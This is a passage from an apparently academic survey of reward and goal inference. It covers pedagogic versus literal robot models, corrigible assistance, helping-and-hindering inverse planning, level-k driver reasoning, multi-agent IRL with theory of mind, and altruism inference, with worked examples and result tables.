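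A literal robot that watches a pedagogic person draws too weak a conclusion. She uses the pavement because the grass is forbidden. The robot correctly infers that this is probably the reason, but still thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. Seeing two more people on the pavement would lower that probability to one in nine.

### Which mistake is worse?

To compare the four pairings, suppose grass is allowed half the time. Count the truth as 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't, and measure the robot's error as the squared difference between its probability and the truth:

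| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the order is the same, apart from possible ties, in every game where human and robot share a payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic humans, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the literal and pedagogic robots. If $U_{ij}$ is the payoff when human $H_i$ works with robot $R_j$, then

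$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human.
2. $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ when the robot is literal, or at least does no worse.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so no other robot does better with a literal human.

The human doesn't have to be a good teacher. She can be irrational in any way, as long as her attempts to teach a literal robot don't leave it worse off. The finding by Ho and colleagues that standard IRL learns more from showing than from doing supports this assumption. The requirement on the robot is stricter, because $R_1$ has to be the best response to the way people actually teach. (The paper twice describes the pedagogic robot as assuming a literal human. This is a slip, and its equations use the pedagogic human.)

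A designer has to choose one robot for a mixture of people. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the smaller average error if more than 60 per cent of those people are teaching, so the ranking doesn't show that a literal robot is always the better choice.

### A test with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-squares demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. Each robot received a demonstration and selected the reward function that was most probable under its model. The pedagogic robot used the 2018 model of belief-directed planning, with the settings that best matched the demonstrations.

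As predicted, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the literal robot may not be better with teachers, but the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage in the situation it was designed for.

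The pedagogic robot did have an advantage when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the model exactly. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in some way that removes this advantage.

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people differ in how much they teach. The literal model was the better description of about 90 per cent of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those who were asked to teach. The rest may have ignored the request or not known how to carry it out. To see what this would do, Milli and Dragan simulated three mixtures:

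| Simulated people in the teaching group | Accuracy of the pedagogic robot |
|---|---|
| 70% teach throughout and 30% never do | 90% |
| Everyone makes half of their choices as a teacher | 97% |
| Each person teaches as often as that participant seemed to | 90% |

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed in any of them. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so this variation explains only part of the result with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

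One possible departure is in the options people think they have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in flashy packaging because she can't see the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. A pedagogic robot is especially prone to this error because it draws strong conclusions from what people don't do. For example, a teacher might have kept to the pavement because the grass was wet that morning, even though grass was allowed.

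### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

An obvious remedy is to give the pedagogic robot a more realistic model of people. This would work in the grass example. If 60 per cent of people were teaching and the robot were given that figure, its average squared error would be 0.08, compared with 0.10 for either of the other robots.

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices. On the real demonstrations, this mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model did, but it didn't make the robot's estimates of the reward function any more accurate.

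A model of people can even predict their actions better and infer their goals worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small set of abstract data, which could describe nine people walking to a park or a shop:

| Destination | North path | Middle path | South path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shop (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose an observer is choosing between two models. In model A, a third of each group takes the middle path, which matches the data exactly. Model B is the same for people going to the park, but two thirds of people going to the shop take the middle path. The nine observed routes are four times as probable under model A, so model A predicts routes better.

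Now the observer sees only the routes and has to infer the destinations, starting from even odds. Both models give the right answer for the north and south paths. For each person on the middle path, model A leaves the odds even, while model B gives a probability of two thirds to the shop. Two of the three people there were in fact going to the shop. The probability assigned to all nine correct destinations is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ under model A and $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 4/27$, which is higher, under model B. (The published proof has a cube in place of the square, which would reverse the result.)

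Model B does better because its error partly cancels an error in the observer's prior. The observer assumed that the park and the shop were equally popular, but twice as many people were going to the shop. With the correct prior, model A would also be the better model for inferring destinations. But an observer seldom knows the correct prior, and any model of people will contain some errors. Milli and Dragan note that designers could fit a model to infer goals well instead of to predict actions well, but that this is much harder to compute.

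### Can the person correct the robot?

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be hard to correct. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already in place. The human has to put the next block at the side if she wants the first shape, but can put it at the side or on top if she wants the second.

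Suppose the robot's initial probability for the first shape is $b$. If she puts the block at the side, a literal robot that expects her never to make a mistake raises this to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 1/4, the result is only 0.4, so the robot finishes the second shape. It also finishes the second shape if she puts the block on top, so she cannot get the first shape. The same is true whenever $b$ is below a third. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

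A pedagogic robot reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because that rules out the first shape. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape. This lets the person get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed.

This is the grass example again, with the first shape in place of forbidden grass. The pedagogic robot therefore makes the same kind of mistake with literal people. If a quarter of people want the first shape and the robot starts with that belief, the share who get the shape they want is:

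| People | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 75% | 100% |
| Not teaching | 75% | 62.5% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds, but Lazarski and Fisac apply a different standard. They argue that a robot should respond to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because this gives people more control over the outcome. The argument is convincing for a robot that someone uses every day, because if she puts a block at the side and gets the wrong shape, she can put it on top next time. It is less convincing for a robot that learns from strangers who may not know it is watching.

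Their guarantee also covers only tasks in which the human and the robot can each work out independently which action stands for which goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions in which both sides learn near-optimal policies. This could reduce the need to agree on a convention beforehand, but both the human and the assistant must follow a prescribed algorithm, and real people may not learn that way.

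### Adapting to people who are not teaching

A system could also start by assuming that people are being informative, and stop when this leads to mistakes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested whether language models do this with spoken or written instructions instead of demonstrations. Some instructions left out a detail. The models could infer it from context with one speaker, but doing so with a more literal speaker often led to errors, and the models received feedback about them.

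| Model | Relied on context with the first speaker | Relied on context with the literal speaker, when feedback suggested it was likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 98% | 79% |
| Claude | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 70% |

All three kept relying on context most of the time, and Claude did not change at all. With such a speaker, some people keep the same interpretation but become less confident in it, while others start to vary their answers. Following instructions is a different task from inferring a reward function, but the result suggests that a system that assumes people are informative may be slow to detect when they aren't.

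### Helping people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot literal and helping the human teach better. Pairing a literal robot with a human who is teaching came second in their theoretical ranking and first with the real demonstrations.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices guidance on how to demonstrate a motor skill, using only eight demonstrations. The guidance came from an algorithm that works out which examples would teach a learner best. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on the skill the novices had practised and by 70 per cent on skills they had not.

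The robot can also ask people to teach it what it needs to know, so that it doesn't have to guess whether they are teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm explains which features of a task its demonstrations have not yet made clear, so that the person can concentrate on those. The study compares this with having the robot perform the task as it has learned it so far and leaving the person to work out what it has learned wrong. It had 12 participants and used standard IRL to learn from their demonstrations.

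## How can goals be inferred from agents that reason about each other?

A teacher has one other mind to consider, and she knows what she wants the student to conclude. Two drivers who reach the same gap in traffic are harder to interpret, because each acts on what she expects the other to do while the other is forming expectations about her. An observer who wants to know how much either driver cares about safety has to interpret both at once.

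The observer therefore has to assume something about what the two agents know about each other. Each may know exactly what the other wants, or know this but misjudge how the other thinks. Or, like strangers put on the same team, they may have to learn each other's goals as they go along.

### Helping and hindering

People who watch simple shapes move around a screen readily see one shape as helping another or getting in its way. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), explained such judgements as inverse planning with two agents. One agent, Small, wants to reach a flower or a tree. The other, Large, may want one of these objects too, or it may have a social goal. With a social goal, its reward depends on Small's:

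$$R_L(s,a_L) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{a_S}\big[R_S(s,a_S)\big] - c(a_L)$$

Here $R_S$ is Small's reward function and $c$ is the cost of Large's action. The formula averages over the actions Small might take, because Large can't be certain what Small will do. The weight $\rho$ is positive if Large wants to help and negative if it wants to hinder, and its size determines how much effort Large will make. The formula doesn't tie helping or hindering to specific actions such as pushing or blocking, so a helper might push Small along, move a boulder out of its path or step aside, depending on which would help Small most.

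Ullman and colleagues assume that Large knows what Small wants. The observer doesn't know, and so has to infer both goals together. For every pair of goals, the model works out how probable the observed moves would be if both agents followed Boltzmann policies. It then adds up the results over Small's possible goals $G_S$ to get the probability of each goal $G_L$ for Large:

$$P(G_L \mid \text{moves}) \;\propto\; P(G_L)\sum_{G_S} P(G_S)\,P(\text{moves} \mid G_L, G_S)$$

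For example, suppose the flower is to Small's left and the tree is to its right. Small is equally likely to want either, and has an 80 per cent chance of stepping towards the one it wants. Large is equally likely to be helping or hindering. It has an 80 per cent chance of pushing Small towards the object Small wants if it is helping, or towards the other object if it is hindering.

| What the observer sees | Probability that Small wants the flower | Probability that Large is helping |
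|---|---|---|
| Large pushes Small left | 50% | 50% |
| Small steps left, then Large pushes it left | 80% | 68% |
| Small steps left, then Large pushes it left ten times | 80% | 80% |
| Small steps left twice, then Large pushes it left | 94% | 76% |

When Large pushes Small to the left, it helps if Small wants the flower and hinders if Small wants the tree, so the push alone isn't evidence that Large is helping. Even after ten such pushes, the observer can't be more confident that Large is helping than that Small wants the flower, and has to watch Small to learn more about Large's goal.

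Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults, who watched 24 encounters in a small maze. Large could push Small around, and in half of the encounters it could also move a boulder. Small could not push anything, and about 40 per cent of its moves failed. The participants saw each encounter at four lengths, and after each video they said whether Large wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping Small or was hindering it.

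The rival model used ten movement cues, such as Large's distance from Small and from each object, and whether those distances were changing. It did not represent goals or plans. A regression on the participants' answers set the weight of each cue. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement.

| Judgement | Planning model | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
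| Large wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Large wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Large is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Which social goal, helping or hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All judgements, after the full video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Movement cues were slightly better than the planning model for inferring simple goals and just as good for detecting that Large had some social goal, but they failed to show which one. In one video, Large passes over both objects and then steps back to block Small's way. This step was strong evidence of hindering for both the participants and the planning model, but the cue model still did not distinguish helping from hindering eight frames later.

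The cue model also transferred badly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the encounters without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation was 0.42, and in the other direction it was 0.36. A boulder gives Large new ways to help that the old cues don't cover.

The planning model's judgments sometimes differed from the participants' early in a video. In one encounter, Small is next to the room with the flower when Large comes up from behind, pushes it one step closer and goes off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way because Small was nearly there and Large could have saved itself the effort. The model's helpers also act only when the other agent has some chance of success, whereas people often help with a cause they think is hopeless. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a better model might have the helper care about the other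 agent's prospects as well as its immediate reward.

As with the food trucks, these figures measure only agreement with human observers.

### Rewards within rewards

Small never wonders what Large is up to. If it did, it could go to meet a helper or find a way round a hinderer. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (2021) describes agents that can do this. Each has a physical goal and a social goal at the same time, and estimates both goals of the other agent from its actions. At reasoning level $l$, the reward of agent $i$ is

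$$R_i^{\,l} = r_i + \chi_{ij}\,\tilde R_j^{\,l-1} - c(a_i)$$

The first term is agent $i$'s reward for its physical goal, and $\chi_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to its estimate of agent $j$'s reward. An agent at level 0 has only a physical goal. An agent at level 1 can also help or hinder another agent, but assumes that the other agent has only a physical goal. At level 2, it allows for the other agent trying to help or hinder it in return. The model nests rewards in a similar way to how interactive POMDPs nest beliefs about the world.

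Leaving out the costs, the reward of agent 1 at level 2 is

$$r_1 + \chi_{12}\,(r_2 + \chi_{21}\,r_1) = (1 + \chi_{12}\chi_{21})\,r_1 + \chi_{12}\,r_2$$

If both weights are 1, this comes to $2r_1 + r_2$. The agent counts its own goal twice, once for itself and once because its partner would be pleased. The total is $2r_1 + 2r_2$ at level 3 and $3r_1 + 2r_2$ at level 4. It keeps growing with each level, so with these weights the agents' rewards are finite only if the nesting stops at some level.

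In the paper's simulations, a yellow robot wants to water a tree. It can move a yellow watering can easily and a red one only with difficulty. When a red robot starts carrying the yellow can to the tree, a level 1 yellow robot follows it around, because it doesn't consider that the red robot might be helping. A level 2 yellow robot works out where the red robot is going and meets it there. When the red robot is hindering instead, the level 1 robot keeps trying and failing to move the yellow can, while the level 2 robot gives up and fetches the red can.

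Twelve people watched ten videos of such encounters and estimated how much the robots cared about their physical and social goals. For social goals, the recursive model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's estimates, compared with 0.81 for Ullman and colagues' model and 0.23 for a model based on movement cues. For physical goals, the correlations were 0.78, 0.72 and 0.08. The recursive model had its clearest advantage at level 2, where the other models usually found little or no social goal.

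The recursive model's advantage over Ullman and colleagues' model is modest, and the test favoured the recursive model because it had generated the robots' behaviour. Both points also apply to a larger comparison of 98 combinations of goals and weights, in which the recursive model's estimates of the social goal correlated with the true values at 0.85 and those of Ullman and colleagues' model at 0.78. The simulated robots also planned optimally and could see everything in the grid except each other's goals.

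### Drivers who reason to different depths

An observer has to assign the robots a level of reasoning before using the recursive model to interpret them. People presumably reason at different levels, and an observer who assigns the wrong one will misread what they want. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer each driver's level and reward function together.

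The model is quantal level-$k$ reasoning, which comes from behavioural game theory. A level 0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A level 1 driver plans on the assumption that everyone else is at level 0, a level 2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Each driver knows what the other wants and chooses with Boltzmann noise.

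For example, suppose two drivers approach a gap that has room for one car, and each can go or give way. Going is worth 2 if the other gives way and −4 if both go, which causes a near miss. Giving way is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, drivers with these identical rewards behave as follows:

| Level | Chance she gives that the other will go | Value of going | How often she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the other | 2.0 | 88% |
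| 1 | 88% | −3.3 | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8 | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | −3.1 | 4% |

The level 1 and level 2 drivers are equally cautious by temperament. The level 1 driver gives way because she expects the other driver to barge through, while the level 2 driver goes because she expects the other driver to give way.

An observer who assumed that everyone reasons at level 1 would wrongly think the level 2 driver expects the other car to go 88 per cent of the time. To explain why she usually goes anyway, the observer would have to infer that a near miss is worth about +1.8 to her, so she would appear to enjoy near misses.

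An observer who knows her rewards can learn a good deal about her level from a single choice. If the observer starts with equal odds on levels 0, 1 and 2 and sees her go once, the probability of level 1 falls to 2 per cent. But levels 0 and 2 remain almost equally likely, and the observer would need to see her in other situations to tell them apart.

In practice the rewards are unknown as well, so Tian and colleagues estimate both in turn. They describe each driver's reward as a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and proceed like this:

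1. Guess the weights for each driver.
2. Compute how drivers with those weights would behave at each level, starting from level 0.
3. For each recorded encounter, start with equal odds on every level and update them by Bayes' rule after each of the driver's actions.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded driving more probable, averaging over the levels according to their current probabilities.
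5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

Tian and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents playing Pac-Man and merging into traffic. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, but the simulated agents followed the level-$k$ model exactly. Tian and colleagues treat the comparison with other methods in these simulations as a check that the program worked.

The more interesting test used recordings of real drivers who had to merge into an occupied lane. The method learned from 30 encounters and then tried to reproduce 15 others. Tian and colleagues compared it with two methods that fix the drivers' reasoning in advance. One assumes that every driver reasons at level 1. The other assigns a leader and a follower, and assumes that each driver already knows the other car's path and responds to it.

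| Method | Average distance from the real paths (lower is better) | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Level inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower assigned | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test encounter, both drivers speed up, then the merging driver eases off slightly and accelerates into the gap once the other slows down. The method that inferred levels reproduced this sequence. With everyone at level 1, both simulated drivers held back at first, as the table of rewards and levels above suggests they would, and the merging car moved only because its lane was running out. Under the leader-and-follower method, each driver made room for the other's recorded path, and the wrong car went first.

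The methods also produced different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane put more weight on progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, since a driver with right of way tends to leave safety to the other driver. With everyone assumed to be at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. With assigned roles, the weights for the driver in the lane depended on where the search began, with some runs favoring safety and others progress.

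Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the comparison can only show which method best reproduces their driving. Milli and Dragan proved that this need not be the method that best infers goals. The test also covered only 15 encounters, so the gap between 93 and 73 per cent is about three encounters. Still, the study used real people in a situation where each had to consider the other, and the simpler assumptions failed in the way the theory predicts.

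Tian and colleagues assume that a driver keeps the same level of reasoning throughout an encounter, but the recordings made them doubt this. In the opening moments, drivers sometimes seemed to compete for control by trying to think further ahead than each other.

### Learning what a teammate wants

Drivers in a merging lane can guess fairly well what the others want, but members of a new team may not be able to. What they do in the first few minutes depends on what they have worked out about each other so far. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* presents MIRL-ToM, a method for this case in which the observer reconstructs what each teammate could have learned about the other. Wu and colleagues tested it in a simulated search for disaster victims.

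The simulated team has a Medic and an Explorer, who move around a grid of locations. Both can search for victims, but only the Medic can treat them or call for help. To evacuate a victim, the two must be in the same place and act at the same time.

The observer begins by writing a list of baseline profiles, each of which is a reward function that a teammate might have. One profile might care only about the task, another only about responding to the teammate, and a third about nothing, so that it acts at random. At the start, each agent gives every profile $m$ some probability $b(m)$ of describing its teammate. After each action $a$ that the teammate takes, the observer updates that belief on the agent's behalf:

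$$b'(m) \;\propto\; P(a \mid m)\,b(m)$$

Suppose the Medic calls and the Explorer takes a step towards it. A task-focused Explorer would do this 60 per cent of the time, a socially focused one 70 per cent of the time, and a random one 20 per cent of the time. If the Medic starts by considering all three profiles equally likely, then after three such steps it should assign 38 per cent to the task profile, 60 per cent to the social one and 1 per cent to the random one. The Medic would soon know that the Explorer was not acting at random, but it would take much longer to tell whether the Explorer was task-focused or socially focused.

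The observer now has a record of what each agent did at every step and of what it probably believed about its teammate at the time. From this the observer infers one agent's reward function at a time, using maximum-entropy IRL. This method applies the idea behind the Boltzmann policy to whole courses of action. The probability of a course of action $\zeta$ rises exponentially with its total reward:

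$$P(\zeta) \;\propto\; e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\zeta)}$$

Here $\phi(\zeta)$ lists how often each event, such as a search or an evacuation, happened, and $\theta$ gives the weight of each in the agent's reward. To find the Medic's weights, the observer simulates a Medic with trial weights, alongside an Explorer that behaves as the real Medic would have expected at each step. If the simulated Medic evacuates fewer victims than the recorded one, the observer raises the weight on evacuation. The observer repeats this until the counts match as closely as possible, and then does the same for the Explorer.

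Wu and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated missions of 25 steps, in which the two agents knew each other's rewards. They varied what the observer assumed about each agent's view of its teammate. The last two rows of the table give the difference between the recorded behaviour and the behaviour of an agent with the learned weights. In the first column, the weights are exactly right, so those two rows show how much two sets of missions differ by chance.

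| | True weights | Teammate's rewards known | Profiles: true, opposite, random | Profiles: random, task, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: answering calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Difference in the Medic's behaviour | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
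| Difference in the Explorer's behaviour | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The method reproduced behaviour well. For comparison, agents given the opposite of the true rewards differed from the record by 30.6 for the Medic and 14.8 for the Explorer. The method did well even when the list of profiles left out the true rewards, which is encouraging because nobody could include them when studying real people.

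It recovered the rewards themselves much less accurately. Wu and colleagues say that the learned weights still reflect the relative importance of some features, since the Medic cares most about dealing with victims if waiting for the Explorer counts as part of that. But the Medic's true reward for waiting was almost nothing, and every version of the method gave waiting about the same weight as evacuating. The Medic often has to wait before an evacuation, which probably makes the two hard to separate. An assistant that used these weights in a setting with no partner to wait for might have little reason to avoid standing still.

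The results depend heavily on the profiles. In another condition, the observer assumed that each agent always believed its teammate had the opposite of its true goals. The inferred weights never settled, because a Medic that expected the Explorer to work against it could not plausibly have behaved as the recorded Medic did. Wu and colleagues suggest building the list of profiles automatically, by adding the reward functions learned in each round to the profiles used in the next.

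With the last list of profiles, it was easy to see that the Medic was mainly concerned with the task, but it remained hard to tell whether the task or social profile fit the Explorer better. Both profiles give the Explorer a reason to go to the Medic, either to get victims evacuated or because it likes to answer calls. The Explorer's true reward contained both motives, so an even split between the profiles was close to the truth. However, the same split could also result from too little evidence about an Explorer with only one motive. An observer could learn more from calls made when no victim was ready, because only the social profile would then give the Explorer a reason to respond.

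In a final test, the simulated agents learned about each other during the mission, as the method assumes. At the start, each considered it equally likely that its teammate had its true rewards, the opposite rewards or none. The learned weights again reproduced the agents' behaviour closely, with differences of about 2.6 for each agent. Real teammates might start with other possibilities in mind or update their beliefs less methodically. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people.

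### Language models, learned programs and neural networks

Someone has to write the profiles by hand, and there are soon too many possible goals and beliefs to check them all. Some recent methods use language models to propose the possibilities. AutoToM (Zhang et al., 2025) uses a language model to suggest what an agent might believe and want, then uses Bayesian inverse planning to find which suggestions best explain the agent's actions. It produces explicit goals and beliefs, but it is slow because it has to call the language model again for each new prediction.

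In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour without inferring goals or beliefs. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, so an observer can predict that a pedestrian will wait without knowing where she is going. Their method, ROTE, shows a language model what an agent has done and asks it to write many short Python programs that would act the same way. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, giving shorter ones a higher prior probability.

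ROTE allows for some noise, because otherwise a single mistake would rule out any program that predicts exactly one action at each step. Suppose there are six possible actions and the noise is set at 10 per cent. The action a program predicts then has probability 0.9, and each of the other five has 0.02. If two programs are the same length, and one predicts all ten of an agent's actions correctly while the other predicts nine, the first ends up 45 times as probable.

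Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on people in a simple grid game with coloured blocks. Ten participants played out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model that simply guessed the next move, and AutoToM. It did about as well as 25 other people who made the same predictions. It was better at some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse at routines with a clearer aim, such as moving the pink blocks.

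This test suited ROTE because the experimenters had asked the players to follow routines. Each person also played alone, with no other mind to respond to. ROTE also did well in a household simulator, where it predicted the next tool an assistant would use while doing chores for someone, but a language model controlled the assistant.

ROTE predicts actions without recovering a reward. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, it explains the woman in the kitchen as following a fixed routine, whatever she wants. Jha and colleagues suggest that this may matter less than it seems if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, though they add that nobody has checked whether ROTE's programs resemble the way people think about each other's minds. A good model of a pedestrian's routine may be enough for a robot that has to avoid her, but a robot designed to help her when her usual crossing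 is closed would need to know where she is going.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, keep beliefs and desires but train a neural network to infer them. Their simulated pedestrians walk to 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has stable preferences among the places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network infers the preferences from a sample of the pedestrian's earlier walks. It infers the beliefs by comparing those walks with the latest ones, since someone who stops going to a favourite café may think it has shut. It then uses the inferred preferences and beliefs, along with the path so far, to predict the destination of the current walk.

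The table shows how often each method identified the right destination when the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training. The Bayesian planner has an advantage because it includes an approximate model of how the simulator generates paths.

| Method | Half the path seen | Three quarters seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts through beliefs and preferences | 34% | 48% | 52% |
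| Same training, but free to bypass them | 28% | 40% | 44% |
| Network that sees only the present path | 26% | 40% | 43% |
| Bayesian planner | 34% | 48% | 94% |

The network represents beliefs and preferences separately, so Doering and colleagues could change one and measure the effect on the prediction. Halfway along a path, replacing a pedestrian's preferences with those of someone looking for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of that kind of destination by 13 to 34 percentage points. Marking the actual destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points.

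The network was also poor at finding false beliefs. Its F1 score for identifying places that a pedestrian thought were closed was 33 per cent. F1 combines the share of these places that the network found with the share of its identifications that were correct. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Steinhardt and Evans warned that an observer might not notice this kind of omission.

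A stricter test compared the network's prediction after such a change with what the simulated pedestrian did when given the same new belief or preference. The prediction matched the pedestrian's exact destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, although that destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47 per cent.

This network does recover something close to a reward, namely preferences among places, because the simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as labels during training. Records of real people lack these labels, and Doering and colleagues have not tested the network on such records. They suggest looking for indirect evidence, such as travellers who change their route only after someone announces that a line is closed. The simulated pedestrians also hold beliefs only about places, so the network has not been tested on agents that respond to other minds.

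These methods also fix the set of goals in advance. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, argues that this limits both human theory of mind and IRL, because in each the observer considers only goals they already know. Someone who had never heard of a postal service could watch a woman put an envelope into a metal box and find no goal that explained it. Uchiyama proposes that people take such a failure as a hint that the world works in some way they don't yet understand, and experiment to find out how. The proposal is untested, but it identifies a case that the other methods would handle badly.

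## Can concern for others be separated from a person's own wants?

In Ullman and colleagues' videos, the large agent either wanted an object for itself or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. People often have both kinds of motive at once, and a single action doesn't show how much each contributed.

Suppose Ada helps Ben carry boxes 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, her log-odds of helping are +1, so helping is worth 1 more to her than not helping. She may enjoy the exercise and not care about Ben. Or she may dislike carrying boxes but care about Ben, who gains 2 from her help. To tell these apart, an observer can replace Ben with Carl, who has a trolley and gains nothing if she helps:

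| Account of Ada | Own reward for helping | Weight on the other's gain | Log-odds with Ben | Log-odds with Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the work | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Dislikes the work but cares about others | −1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

She would help Carl 73 per cent of the time on the first account, but only 27 per cent on the second. If the observer starts with even odds and she refuses Carl three times in a row, the second account becomes 95 per cent probable. More observations of her with Ben would not have changed the odds.

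If her log-odds with Carl are −1, the observer knows that her own reward is −1 and that her concern for Ben adds 2, but not how much weight she gives to Ben's gain. The 2 could come from a weight of 1 on a gain of 2 or a weight of 4 on a gain of 0.5. To tell which, the observer has to learn from Ben's own choices how much he wants the boxes moved.

### A reward in two parts

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem for agents that interact repeatedly. Each agent $i$ has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$, which is the weight it gives to others' rewards relative to its own. In a group of $n$ agents, its total reward is

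$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{\text{others}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the other $n-1$ agents' intrinsic rewards. Jack Sawyer proposed a scale of this kind in 1966. At 0 an agent ignores other people, at 1 it cares about them as much as about itself, and at −1 it values harming them as much as benefiting itself. If everyone is at −1, the total rewards sum to zero and the group is in pure competition. If everyone is at $n-1$, they all have the same total reward and form a perfect team.

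The average includes only what the others want for themselves, so rewards can't grow with every level of reasoning. They could grow that way in the recursive model of helping and hindering because it also counted the other agent's pleasure in helping.

Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so Ada can benefit Ben only by changing the state. When she lifts a box, he isn't rewarded directly, but the van is fuller, which benefits him later. If nothing came later, the altruism term would be the same whatever she did, and an observer could infer nothing about it from her choice. The gain of 2 in the example must therefore represent the discounted value of what happens next.

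Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for their proofs that each group has reached a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a QRE, every agent follows a Boltzmann policy given how the others actually behave:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \bar Q_i(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is the agent's expected total reward, averaged over what the others might do. Drivers who reason to different depths can be wrong about each other, but in a QRE everyone's expectations are correct.

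### What one group leaves open

A lone agent's behaviour already leaves its reward ambiguous, and other agents make this worse. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose they get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who sees two perfectly rational hunters always choose stag learns only that neither would gain by switching alone, which would also be true if they each got −10 for hunting hare together.

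Noisy hunters reveal more, because how often a hunter chooses stag shows how much better stag is on average, given what the partner does. But Freihaut and Ramponi show that the observer can recover only this average, not the reward for each combination of actions. In their example, two hunters have the same rewards, but the noisier one chooses stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. An observer who knows both noise levels can work out from these figures that stag is better by 3 when the partner hunts stag and that hare is better by about 1 when the partner hunts hare, but cannot work out the four payoffs themselves.

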